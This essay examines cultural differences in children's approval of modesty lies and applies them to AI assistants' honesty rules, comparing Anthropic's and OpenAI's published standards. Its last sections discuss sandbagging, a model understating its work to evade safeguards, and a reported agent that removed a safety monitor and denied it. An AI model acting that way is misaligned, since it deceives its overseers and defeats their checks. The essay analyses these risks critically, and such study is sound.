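Children elsewhere also start to appreciate modesty at about eight, so that timing is only suggestive. Banerjee (2000), in *The development of an understanding of modesty*, found that children preferred modest replies to immodest ones from that age. The children most sensitive to how people deal with one another were the most likely to rate modest replies highly. According to Watling and Banerjee, a 1982 study by Yoshida, Kojo and Kaku found that eight-year-olds in Japan already understood that modesty would make their peers think better of them. Children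 may become able to follow the social reasoning at about eight, whatever they are reading at school.

The parable also teaches something different from what the experiments measured. A pupil can avoid boasting by saying nothing, but to approve of Alex's denial, she has to accept that modesty can justify a false answer to a direct question.

Results from Taiwan partly test the school explanation. Fu and Lee say that schools there stressed honesty but did not include modesty in the early moral curriculum, yet Taiwanese children showed the modesty effect. They attribute it to the traditional values that Taiwan and the mainland share. But in their original paper, Lee and colleagues thought children probably learned those values "in home and at school". Teachers can teach modesty without a formal lesson, by praising a quiet helper or correcting a show-off. The Taiwanese results suggest that the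 effect does not depend on the formal curriculum, but they provide little evidence about the rest of school life.

Children also find moral examples in stories. Landsberger (2001), in *Learning by What Example*, writes that Chinese moral education has long relied on models of good conduct, in the belief that correct ideas follow from correct behaviour. One collection for young readers on the Chinese-learning site Huayuworld has a tale about a man who doesn't like to claim credit for his deeds, followed by one about an honest man. A child could easily accept both lessons without asking what to do when they conflict.

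Modesty is only one of the values in such books. J.D. Warren, of the University of California, Riverside, describes a comparison of storybooks from China, the United States and Mexico. The Chinese books largely celebrated learning and hard work. In one, a cat eats badly written letters, so the children practise until their writing is too good and the cat goes hungry. They then write some sloppy letters to feed it. The story is about diligence and kindness, but it also shows children hiding their ability for someone else's good.

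Canadian children's dislike of modest denials may be learned as well. Western schools often single out good performance, and the media tell children that it is good to be special, according to *Young children's overestimation of performance* (2021). A child used to hearing her name read out for good work may see no reason for Alex to hide his.

### The reasons children give

A rating doesn't show which of these lessons a child has in mind. In *Cultural differences in moral justifications enhance understanding of Chinese and Canadian children's moral decisions*, Lau, Cameron and colleagues (2013) therefore looked at how children from both countries justified their decisions. But when Sweet and colleagues asked about the cheating teams, they found that Chinese children don't always give the reasons that the word "collectivist" would suggest.

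Japanese pupils' motives for hiding a good deed also changed with age. In *Children's Motives for Admitting to Prosocial Behavior* (2016), pupils from third grade to the second year of junior high said whether they would admit to a good deed, and why. Willingness to admit it peaked in fourth grade and then declined. Elementary pupils approved of being honest about the deed, but junior high pupils, especially girls, were less likely to approve.

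The second-year junior high pupils were also less negative than fifth graders about keeping quiet to make a good impression. The older pupils may have learned that hiding a good deed can earn more credit than announcing it. If so, children become more modest with age partly because they become more socially skilled. This explanation fits Banerjee's finding about socially sensitive children, and it means that children may approve of modesty lies for reasons other than putting the group first.

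### Confucian, collectivist or narrower

Fu and Lee trace the modesty effect to Confucianism, which treats humility as a virtue, and to collectivism. China, Taiwan and Japan can't separate the two explanations, because all three have Confucian traditions and psychologists usually class all three as collectivist. (Fu and Lee add South Korea to the places with the effect, but the four papers they cite for this had participants in China, Taiwan, Japan, Canada and the United States.)

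Iran is a more useful case because it has no Confucian tradition. Shohoudi Mojdehi told twenty stories to each of 180 children in Iran, 180 Canadian children and 60 Persian Canadian children, all aged five to eleven. The children in Iran were more inclined than the Canadian children to rate modesty lies positively, and the difference grew with age, as it had between Chinese and Canadian children.

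Some of the stories involved *taarof*, a Persian system of courtesy in which people use polite, complimentary phrases to create trust and mutual respect. A taxi driver may say that the ride is free, for instance, and expect the passenger to insist on paying. Persian children rated false statements of this kind more positively than Canadian children did. A Canadian child who doesn't know the custom hears the driver say something untrue. Persian children have learned how to interpret such statements, so they may hear an offer that nobody is supposed to accept and not think anyone is being deceived.

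Singapore complicates the collectivist explanation as well as the Confucian one.

| Participants | Confucian tradition | Usually classed as collectivist | More approving of modesty lies than the Western group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mainland Chinese children | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Taiwanese children | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Japanese children | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Iranian children | No | Yes | Yes |
| Singaporean adults | Yes, for most | Yes | No |

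The Iranian children show that a society doesn't need Confucianism to approve of modesty lies. The Singaporeans in the questionnaire by O'Connor and colleagues, most of them ethnic Chinese, suggest that neither a Confucian heritage nor a reputation for collectivism is enough for people to approve of them. The comparison is rough because the Singaporeans were adults judging different stories. They also scored no higher on collectivism than the Canadians.

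Children probably learn specific customs, which fits the evidence better than collectivism as the cause. A child with no general preference for the group over the individual can still learn the Chinese rule of doing good deeds without leaving one's name, or the rules of taarof, though collectivism may help such customs survive. Learning specific customs would also explain why Chinese children can approve of Alex's denial and still condemn a lie told for a team that cheated.

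### Shared concepts or different ones

Psychologists disagree about how much moral reasoning differs between cultures, and Bower's Science News article *Morality Play* gives two opposing views. Charles Helwig, of the University of Toronto, thinks cultural values shape moral development far less than the concerns that children everywhere share, such as not harming others and having some control over their own lives. Shinobu Kitayama, of the University of Michigan, thinks Eastern and Western moral reasoning differ fundamentally.

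Helwig's team interviewed 384 children, teenagers and young adults from Toronto, the city of Nanjing and a farming village in Shandong. In one story, a boy knocks another child down while trying to take his ball. The boy's mother then reasons with him, compares him unfavourably with his friends, says he has shamed the family, or tells him she loves him less.

Chinese participants said their own parents most often used unfavourable comparisons, while Canadians said theirs most often used reasoning. Yet participants in all three places rated reasoning as very good, starting between the ages of seven and ten, so the Chinese children had not simply come to approve of whatever their parents did. Participants often disapproved of threats to withdraw love, especially after age ten, although they thought such threats would work.

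Kitayama accepts that Chinese children understand autonomy, but says that collective values still dominate their lives. In his view, only individualistic Westerners put a high value on personal freedom and rights, while Asians care more about the duties of their roles. On this account, children in Nanjing and Toronto could both dislike a harsh mother and still differ in their main moral goals.

Other research partly supports each side. For *American and Chinese Children's Evaluations of Personal Domain Events* (2014), Smetana, Wong and colleagues interviewed 267 children aged five, seven and ten in Hong Kong and the United States. Most children in both places accepted that people may make their own choices in personal matters, though the youngest Chinese children were less sure when the choice mattered little to the person's identity. The children mostly said that a child should obey a mother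 who forbade such a choice, but would feel bad about it.

In *Moral Judgment Among Chinese Urban and Rural Students* (2025), nearly half of the junior high pupils said that someone under attack has a right to hit back. Chinese students judged such cases differently depending on whether their own interests were at stake, whereas an earlier American study found no significant difference of that kind. The paper concludes that what people count as a moral or a personal matter varies with culture.

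None of these studies was about modesty lies, but they help to test whether discipline explains the difference between China and Canada. In Shohoudi Mojdehi's sample, children whose mothers relied mainly on reasoning were more favourable to modesty lies than those whose mothers relied on asserting their power. If that explained the gap between the countries, Canadian children, whose parents reportedly reason with them most, should approve of these lies more than Chinese children do. Chinese children approve of them more, so discipline may help to explain why families differ, but it doesn't seem to explain why the countries do.

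North Americans also make exceptions to honesty. Bower describes studies by Elliot Turiel, a psychologist at the University of California, Berkeley, in which American teenagers said honesty was good but that they could lie to get around some of their parents' demands. Most accepted lying to a parent who told them to avoid friends of another race or not to date a certain person. These lies protect a personal choice, whereas the lies Chinese eleven-year-olds excuse are told to avoid claiming credit.

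Kitayama can fairly say that these exceptions follow each culture's values, but they don't amount to a fundamentally different way of reasoning. The Chinese and Canadian children disagreed about Alex's answer, but they agreed that tidying the room was good and that a child who has done something bad should admit it. Helwig's view fits the modesty experiments better, as long as it allows that children can learn to judge the same statement in opposite ways.

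Children may follow their culture on modesty yet criticise its use of shaming as discipline. This is perhaps because being shamed hurts, whereas a small act of modesty requires little sacrifice and pleases adults.

### Whether the effect has changed since the 1990s

Fu and Lee say they discovered the modesty effect in 1995. They argue in their review that, although China has since become much richer, the effect has remained stable for nearly thirty years because it comes from a deep layer of Chinese culture. Other researchers in the same journal issue found change. A self-interested kind of individualism has grown, and unusual names have become more common, which the researchers take as a sign that people want to be unique. Fu and Lee regret that nobody in the issue studied what had stayed the same.

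The review's evidence is a chart of ratings from six studies published between 1997 and 2016. Only four compared Chinese children with Canadians, the comparison needed to calculate the modesty effect. Fu, Brunet and colleagues tested only Chinese children, and Heyman, Itakura and Lee tested Japanese and American ones. Lee is an author of all six studies, and the review doesn't describe a systematic search for other results.

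The chart also covers a shorter period than the claim, since it stops at 2016, and studies can be published long after their data were collected. According to the publication list of Cameron Child and Teen Studies, Cameron's team presented a poster in 2007 comparing the modesty of Chinese Canadian and mainland children, so some of the data published in 2012 may have been at least five years old. Later experiments can't simply be added to the chart because they used different tasks. Fengling Ma and colleagues asked in 2019 whether modest liars were trustworthy, and the 2026 experiments made participants choose between two people.

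Fu and Lee also point to Taiwan and Japan, which became rich before mainland China did and still show the effect. This is decent evidence that wealth doesn't eliminate it, but we can't tell whether it stayed the same size, because nobody measured it in either place before they became rich.

A stable modesty effect would also be hard to explain by collectivism if Chinese people have become less collectivist, because the effect should then have shrunk. If it hasn't, either the relevant part of collectivism has survived or something else sustains the effect. Calling the cause "deep culture" doesn't settle this unless researchers can identify the deep values before seeing which ones last.

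The migration results are another reason to doubt the word "deep". A norm that disappears among children born in another country can't be very deeply fixed in anyone. It could still last for decades in China if each new class of pupils learns it from adults who learned it the same way.

To find out whether the effect has changed, researchers would have to present the 1997 stories, with the same seven-point chart, to new groups of seven-, nine- and eleven-year-olds in both countries. The new Chinese sample would need a similar mix of rural and urban families, because a higher proportion of city children could be mistaken for a change in values.

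Comparing today's children with today's adults can't separate the effects of age from those of generation. *Development and Validation of the Chinese Modesty Scale (CMS)* (2018) has the same problem. It surveyed 1,068 Chinese people aged 20 to 53 and found that working people valued modesty for its own sake more than students did.

The samples would also need to be much larger. Suppose the gap between a child's ratings of the modesty lie and the immodest truth has a standard deviation of 2 points, and researchers test 40 children of one age in each country in each of two years. The change in the modesty effect then has a standard error of √(4 × 2² ÷ 40), or about 0.63 points, which gives a 95% margin of error of about ±1.2 points. In the invented example for eleven-year-olds, the effect was 4 points, so a drop of a quarter would fall within the margin of error. Reducing the margin to half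 a point would take about 250 children in each group. The researchers would also need to decide beforehand how small a change counts as stability, because failing to detect a change does not show that there was none.

They should keep the stories about misdeeds too, to check that any change is specific to modesty.

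## Whether AI assistants can keep one standard of honesty

The company behind an AI assistant such as ChatGPT or Claude has to set an *honesty standard*, a rule stating which false or misleading statements the assistant may make, and to whom. It must do this before knowing who will ask, and the assistant's users grew up in China, Canada and many other countries. The children's studies suggest a difficulty, since a reply that seems gracious to one user could seem dishonest to another. But none of those studies covered machines, so applying them to AI assistants is an inference.

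### What the published rules allow

*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) describes the values and behavior that Anthropic currently wants from Claude, the AI model it makes. Anthropic published the document in January 2026 and uses it in training. It sets a higher standard of honesty than most people practise. Claude should basically never lie to or actively deceive anyone it interacts with. Many people think it is fine to say they love a present they dislike. Claude should not tell even white lies of this kind, though it may keep an opinion to itself.

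This rule covers what Claude sincerely asserts. The constitution treats "performative assertions" differently, because both sides understand that they don't express Claude's own view. Mowshowitz, in *The Claude Constitution's Ethical Framework*, gives the examples of arguing as devil's advocate and playing a character. So a persuasive essay that Claude writes at a user's request is not a lie, though Claude may have other reasons to refuse, such as harm to others.

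A business that builds a product on Claude can give Claude another name and personality, and can tell it not to reveal which model the product runs on. The business can't have Claude deny being Claude, or claim to be human when someone sincerely asks.

OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, calls its rules for AI behavior the Model Spec. The edition of October 29, 2026 was the eighth since May 2024, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、AIの行動指針「Model Spec」改定* (2026), which compares it with the previous one. OpenAI arranged the new edition under five values: faithfulness to human intent, minimizing harm, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) summarizes honesty as being truthful about what the model knows, does and is uncertain about.

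The October 2025 edition of OpenAI's *Model Spec* has a rule headed "Do not lie". By default, the assistant should not mislead users, developers or third parties, either by saying something untrue or by withholding something that would materially change the user's understanding. White lies break the rule. In one example, a user who has cheated on a girlfriend asks whether she will ever forgive it. The assistant may not say "I'm sure she'll forgive you" to relieve the user's anxiety. In the approved answer, it sympathizes, admits that it can't predict what she will do, and offers to talk about rebuilding trust.

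OpenAI let users and companies relax this rule if they did so explicitly. In another example, a company has built a bot called Fred on GPT-4 and doesn't want customers to know. When a user asks Fred whether it runs on GPT-4, the approved reply is that it isn't sure. OpenAI adds that misleading people with its models may still violate its usage policies. Under Anthropic's rules, Claude could decline to answer the question, but "I'm not sure" would presumably count as a lie.

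For fiction and similar writing, the 2025 test is whether the user reasonably expects the truth. The assistant may supply made-up government statistics for a satirical article because the user who asked for them doesn't expect them to be true. It may also argue one side of a debate on request.

The 2026 edition appears to keep this general approach. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, found it similar to the previous edition in philosophy and practice. Users can still explicitly override "user"-level principles, which in the 2025 edition included the rule against lying. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, reports that most rules remain defaults and that OpenAI admits its models do not yet fully follow them.

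OpenAI also added a rule at the "root" level, which no instruction in a conversation can override. It requires GPT to cooperate with people who have the authority to monitor, correct or stop it, and not to hide or falsify relevant information. 日本時事新聞 reports a separate new rule that GPT should follow the social and professional norms of the situation. In some places those norms favor a modest denial, so the two kinds of rule could conflict. Under the 2025 wording, honesty would take priority, because only an explicit instruction could lift the rule against lying, and a custom is at most an implicit one.

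### Agreeing on what is true

Owain Evans, Owen Cotton-Barratt and colleagues proposed holding AI to one strict standard in *Truthful AI* (2021), before either document appeared. (Owain Evans is not the Evans who studied the staged chess contest.) They argued, in part, that people could agree on truthfulness more easily than on most other values they might want an AI to have. That is plausible, because two people with opposite views on taxation can still agree on what last year's tax rate was.

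They distinguished truthfulness, which means not stating falsehoods, from honesty, which means not stating what one believes to be false. A system that believes and repeats a mistake from its training data is honest but untruthful. The published rules deal mainly with honesty, though OpenAI's and Anthropic's requirements to admit uncertainty should also prevent some honest mistakes.

The children's studies support part of the 2021 claim. Most children in Taiwan, mainland China and Canada agreed that a modest denial was a lie, but disagreed about whether it was a good thing to say. So people may agree fairly easily on whether a sentence is true and still disagree about when someone should say it. An honesty standard has to settle both questions, and the second looks more like the contested values that Evans and Cotton-Barratt hoped to avoid.

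### An argument against one standard

A critic could turn that disagreement into an argument:

1. An assistant should be honest in the way its users think right.
2. Users raised in different cultures approve of different falsehoods.
3. So no single rule suits them all.

The first step sounds like ordinary respect for users. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* expresses a related hope that models will understand human values well enough to use good judgment in cases their instructions don't cover. If those values include modesty, an assistant that treats every modest denial as a failing has apparently misunderstood them.

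But "the way its users think right" could refer to how people should speak to each other or to how a machine should speak to them. The experiments measured only the first, and the people who rated Alex's denial were onlookers, not the teacher he misled. A mother in Shanghai could be proud of a son who answers like Alex and still want her assistant to tell her truthfully whether it has paid the electricity bill.

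People can approve of a modesty lie without wanting the liar's company, since the Chinese participants in the 2026 experiments mostly preferred the truth-teller. They are therefore less likely to prefer a machine that lies, although they were judging pupils and other adults, not machines.

Alex's answer is appealing partly because he gives up praise that he could have enjoyed. An assistant, unlike a pupil, has no standing among classmates to lose, so it shows little generosity by denying its part in a piece of work, and somebody else probably gets the credit.

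AI assistants also have more varied audiences than most people do. A Tehran taxi driver can say that the ride is free because his passengers know he still expects to be paid. OpenAI's models serve hundreds of millions of people, many of whom don't share one another's conventions. If an assistant says "I'm really not very good at this," one user might take it as a courtesy, while another might believe it and take her question elsewhere. An assistant therefore can't rely on shared custom to keep a polite falsehood from deceiving anyone. Askell and colleagues similarly think that Claude's position and influence in society make honesty more important for it than for an individual person.

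These replies weaken the first step, but researchers could test it directly. They could tell the classroom story with either a pupil or a classroom robot doing the tidying, and have children in China and Canada rate the denial and the honest answer from each. If the modesty effect were 4 points for the pupil and close to zero for the robot, the children would be applying the norm only to people. If it were 4 points for both, the critic would have much better evidence. Half the participants should also play the teacher, because people may judge a denial differently when it misleads them.

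The second step is sound for modesty lies but should be narrowed for other lies, because Chinese and Canadian children judged lies about misdeeds much alike in 1997. Culture is also a poor guide to how any particular user will judge a lie. Canadian-born children of Chinese families answered much as white Canadian children did, and Chinese adults in 2026 split about evenly over whether a modest liar or an honest person deserved more praise.

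Even if both premises are true, the conclusion doesn't follow, because people who approve of a falsehood don't necessarily demand it. A single rule can suit two groups if every situation has at least one reply that both accept, which may be something other than the modest lie or a blunt claim of credit.

| Possible reply to "Who tidied the room?" | Canadian children | Chinese children aged eleven |
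|---|---|---|
| "I didn't do it." | Bad | Good |
| "I did it." | Good | Good, but less so than at seven |
| "I did, but it only took a few minutes." | Not tested | Not tested |

The second row is a problem for the critic, since the Chinese eleven-year-olds in 1997 still rated the honest answer as good. The Chinese adults of 2001, who rated it as bad, are better evidence for the critic's view. With them, an assistant under a strict rule against lying might need to give the third kind of answer, which is true (if the job was quick) and plays down the deed. Ma and colleagues have proposed an experiment on this sort of modesty. If Chinese adults liked such answers and Canadians didn't mind them, one rule against lying could work for both.

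Candor can still give offence. An assistant that announces "I found the error that your whole team missed" tells the truth but phrases it badly. No child in these studies was asked whether a machine can sound boastful, or only tactless towards the people it outdid. Either way, the assistant can avoid offence through what it chooses to mention and how it phrases it. Those choices can vary from user to user while the assistant keeps the same standard for which statements are false.

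### When silence gives the answer away

Tact often means saying nothing, but the children's stories are built around a direct question, and someone who dodges a direct question may answer it by dodging. Suppose Alex's teacher thinks that any of 25 pupils is equally likely to have tidied the room, so the chance that it was Alex is 4%. Suppose too that 80% of pupils who had done it would dodge her question, compared with 5% of those who hadn't. (These figures are invented.) If Alex dodges, the chance that he did it becomes

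(0.04 × 0.80) ÷ (0.04 × 0.80 + 0.96 × 0.05) = 0.032 ÷ 0.080 = 40%

The child has said nothing false, but his teacher is now ten times as likely to be right about him. This may not matter much for a modest child, but it does for someone with a real secret.

Dodging a question would reveal nothing if people did it equally often whether or not they had something to hide. OpenAI used this reasoning in the 2025 Spec. In one example, an assistant has strictly confidential instructions never to use the word "delve". If a user asks whether its instructions include that word, it should refuse to say, because it would refuse whether or not the word was there. After trying other questions, the user demands a yes or no on whether the assistant has recently seen part of the instruction. The Spec approves of the assistant lying by answering "NO".

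OpenAI made an exception to its "Do not lie" rule for cases where a direct question about confidential information left the assistant no quiet way to avoid answering. It ranked the possible outcomes from best to worst: a good answer, a refusal, misleading by omission, an outright lie, and revealing the confidential information. It described such exchanges as extremely unlikely in normal use, and it allowed the lie only for information that someone had explicitly marked as confidential or that a higher rule protected.

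Modesty is a much weaker reason for an AI assistant to lie. An assistant that has done good work has no secret to protect, and it can usually say something true without boasting. Its maker can also choose one policy for all its conversations, which a child facing one teacher can't do. If an assistant always answers questions about credit by describing who did what, users can't infer anything from its doing so in a particular conversation.

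### Four requests

Mowshowitz's main new criticism of the 2026 Spec is that many of its examples have obvious answers, so they help little with difficult cases. Four invented requests modelled on the children's stories are harder to answer.

Mei, an engineer, has spent two days on a fault in her company's billing software. She gives the records to an AI assistant, which traces the fault to a wrongly converted date. Mei tests the repair. Her manager, who uses the same assistant, asks it who solved the problem.

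"Mei did" is a modesty lie, like Alex's. His lie keeps only a small fact from his teacher, but Mei's manager may use the answer to decide whom to promote or how closely someone needs to review the assistant's next repair. "I did" is closer to the truth, but it leaves out Mei's share and may embarrass her. A better answer is that Mei narrowed the search to the billing records, the assistant found the faulty date, and Mei confirmed the repair. This is short and true, and nobody from Toronto or Hangzhou has an obvious reason to find it boastful. It also fits the 2025 Spec, under which the assistant should be forthright about its capabilities and actions.

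The next user has won a sales award and wants help with her acceptance speech. She asks for a line saying she was just lucky and her colleagues deserve the prize. The assistant knows from her notes that she outsold everyone by a wide margin.

The user is the speaker here, so her audience will hear the line as hers, and they have probably heard many like it. If they know her results, they are no more deceived than spectators who hear a champion call herself "not very good". The assistant should write the speech without adding her sales figures for accuracy, because refusing or adding them would apply its own honesty rule to her manners. If she later asks privately whether she was just lucky, it should tell her what the figures show.

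The speech could go too far if she named a particular colleague as the winner of the largest contract and the company paid bonuses on that basis, because the listeners would then have a practical reason to care whether it was true. The assistant could point this out and suggest thanking the colleague for something he actually did. It should also not write a modest speech merely because she writes in Chinese. According to 日本時事新聞, the 2026 Spec has GPT briefly explain important trade-offs between reasonable approaches when it has reason to think the user would like to compare them. The assistant could do this by offering two opening lines, one modest and one proud.

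In a harder case, an adult engineer has built most of a school robotics team's robot, which the contest forbids. The captain asks an assistant to write to the judges that the pupils did all the work.

This letter would also carry someone else's name, so a rule that covers only the assistant's own claims would not prevent the assistant from writing it. The letter is objectionable because the judges will rely on it, to the disadvantage of teams that followed the rules. Appealing to collectivist culture wouldn't help the captain's case much, because Chinese children in the 2010 experiment judged lies about a team's cheating more harshly than American children did. The assistant should refuse to write the false statement and could offer to draft an honest one, perhaps asking whether the team may enter another category.

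Under the 2025 Spec, the assistant should by default not mislead third parties, but the captain's explicit instruction overrides that default. Any refusal would then have to be based on OpenAI's other rules. Under Anthropic's approach, too, the reason to refuse would be the harm to the other teams, since Claude would not be making the claim itself.

If the assistant is filling in the entry form on its own, it comes close to making the claim itself when it answers "Did anyone outside the team help?", because nobody else reads the answer before it goes in. Leaving the box empty might give the team away, for the same reason that Alex's silence might. The assistant can stop and tell the captain that it won't submit the form with a false answer, which leaves the team to decide whether to confess.

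A father in Vancouver writes that his son tidied a classroom and told the teacher he hadn't. The father asks whether that was wrong.

An assistant forbidden to tell modesty lies need not condemn them. Its honesty standard limits what it may assert about the boy, and it could sincerely say "that was a kind thing to do." It could say that his answer was false, that many people would admire his reasons, and that others would prefer him to answer his teacher truthfully. It might add that a Canadian teacher could take the boy at his word and thank another child.

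The 2025 Spec gives an example of this manner. A user asks what a jirga is, and the approved answer explains how these councils of elders in parts of Afghanistan and Pakistan resolve disputes, why people value them and why others criticize them. OpenAI rejects as judgmental an answer that says modern courts should probably replace jirgas. The father deserves similar treatment, but because he has asked for a judgment, the assistant may give one if it makes clear that people disagree.

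An AI assistant should not guess a father's background from his surname and give the verdict he would like. According to Newsroom America, the 2026 Spec lets users ask for a particular perspective, but GPT should not infer one merely from a guess about what they want to hear. Some of the advice can still depend on circumstances, since a father in Hangzhou might not need the warning about how a Canadian teacher would understand the denial.

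### Why modest machines mislead their overseers

In three of these cases, too much modesty would do limited damage. It could do more when the listener supervises the AI, because supervisors rely partly on a system's reports about itself to decide how much freedom and how much checking it needs.

Suppose a company plans to add safeguards once a model can complete half of a set of 20 difficult tasks. The model completes 12 of them without help, but for five of the 12 it credits a human colleague with the decisive step. Evaluators who believe it will count seven successes out of 20, or 35%, instead of 60%. The company then releases the model without the extra safeguards. (The numbers are invented, and careful evaluators would check the records as well as ask.)

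AI researchers say a system is *sandbagging* when it deliberately performs below its ability, usually in a test. A model that reports modestly on its work still does the work as well as ever, but its report can likewise lead evaluators to underestimate it. They would also find it hard to tell why the model was being modest, because one that plays down its ability out of trained politeness could write the same sentence as one that does so to avoid restrictions.

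False credit can also make reviewers less careful in ordinary work. If the billing records list Mei as the author of a repair that software wrote, a reviewer may assume that an experienced engineer has thought it through, and so test it less thoroughly.

Allowing denials only for good deeds would also require an AI to judge for itself which of its deeds were good. Alex's teacher already knew that someone had done something helpful when she asked her question, but a supervisor who asks "Who changed this file?" may be trying to find out whether the change was good. If the AI was mistaken about that, it would conceal an error while believing it was being modest. OpenAI's new root-level rule rests on a similar worry that GPT may be wrong even when it is confident, and does not let GPT's judgment take precedence over the legitimate decisions of the people responsible for it.

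Constantin reports OpenAI's account, from October 2026, of an agent that removed a safety monitor and then denied having done so. The agent was lying about a misdeed, which Chinese and Canadian children both condemned, rather than being modest. But an AI's "I didn't do it" is more useful to investigators if AIs never say it falsely out of modesty.

An AI that overstates its work misinforms people too, and one trained only against modesty could learn to exaggerate. Supervisors need reports that are as accurate as possible. The children's studies don't show that training an assistant to be modest with users would make it understate its ability to evaluators. Developers could test for this risk, and they can mostly avoid it by teaching modesty as a way of phrasing true statements.

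### Four rules compared

Companies could respond to differences between users by holding everything the assistant writes to a strict honesty rule while letting it tactfully stay silent, varying the rule by culture, letting each user set the rule, or applying a strict rule only to the assistant's own claims. The table applies each option to the four requests.

| Rule | Who solved the problem? | Modest speech | Letter hiding the cheating | Was the boy's denial wrong? |
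|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict, with tactful silence | True answer or none | Leaves out the false modesty | Refuses | Same facts for everyone |
| Varies by culture | May deny its part | Writes it where modesty is customary | Depends on the culture's view | Depends on the user's presumed culture |
| Set by the user | Denies its part if told to | Writes it | Writes it unless another rule forbids it | Reassures the father if he asked for that |
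| Strict for its own claims | True answer | Writes it | Needs a separate rule about harm | Same facts for everyone |

The first rule is the easiest to state but the most awkward to follow. An assistant that followed it would edit the award winner's speech for accuracy, and the rule would need exceptions for novels, satire and debating practice before anyone could use it. Those exceptions would soon make it similar to the last rule. Silence also helps less than it seems to, because a refusal can reveal a lot.

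Varying the rule by culture gives the most weight to the findings about children, but it depends on guesses that those findings don't support. An assistant could not have inferred from nationality how the Chinese adults of 2026 divided over praise, or which children in Vancouver had learned which norm. Labelling a setting "collectivist" might also have made the assistant more lenient about the robotics team's letter, even though Chinese children were stricter than Canadian children.

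A wrong guess would also do more damage when the user wanted the truth, because someone given a polite falsehood may never find out. A user who wanted a modest denial and got a frank answer can see that at once and ask for a gentler tone. And if Mei's manager in Shanghai was told "Mei did" while another in Toronto got the true account, the two could end up arguing only because the assistant had told them different things.

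OpenAI has ruled out this approach for ChatGPT, at least under the 2025 edition of its rules. ChatGPT's localization may not override any principle above the "guideline" level, except to comply with the law, and the rule against lying was then one level above that.

Letting users set the rule avoids the guessing. A nervous writer who tells an assistant to praise her next three drafts regardless of quality has consented, and she knows how little the praise means. This is a problem when someone other than the person who set the rule hears the falsehood. Fred's customers never agreed to let it say it wasn't sure what it was, and the contest judges had no say in the captain's instructions. A user should be able to waive her own claim to the truth, but not the claims of strangers or of the people who oversee the system. OpenAI's root-level rule already protects the overseers, whatever a user asks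 for.

Permission can also become outdated. 日本時事新聞 describes an example in the 2026 Spec about a user who once asked GPT not to let them order sweets on impulse and now wants a lava cake. GPT should ask whether this is a deliberate exception rather than simply place the order or flatly refuse. Similarly, the writer who wanted praise in March may be about to send her manuscript to a publisher in June, so the assistant should check whether she still wants only praise before it calls the draft finished.

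A rule that is strict only about the assistant's own claims handles most of the four requests best. Under it, the assistant tells Mei's manager the truth, and the award winner can be as modest as she likes. The rule is also close to Anthropic's published approach. It needs a second rule about helping people deceive others, because the first alone would allow the cheating letter. The second rule can be based on harm, on which the children's judgments differed less between countries than they did on modesty.

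An assistant can follow such a rule everywhere while varying its manners. In Hangzhou it might mention Mei's part first and its own briefly, and in Toronto it might describe both in the order they happened, but it would give the same facts in both cities.

The standard is weakest where it is unclear which claims are the assistant's own. An assistant clearly writes for someone else when it drafts a letter for the captain to sign, and for itself when it answers the manager. But more and more of its work falls between the two, such as booking, applying, negotiating and replying to email under a user's name. One workable test is whether the recipient would think a person had read and approved the statement. If nobody has, the assistant should hold it to the standard for its own claims, even if the user's name is at the bottom.
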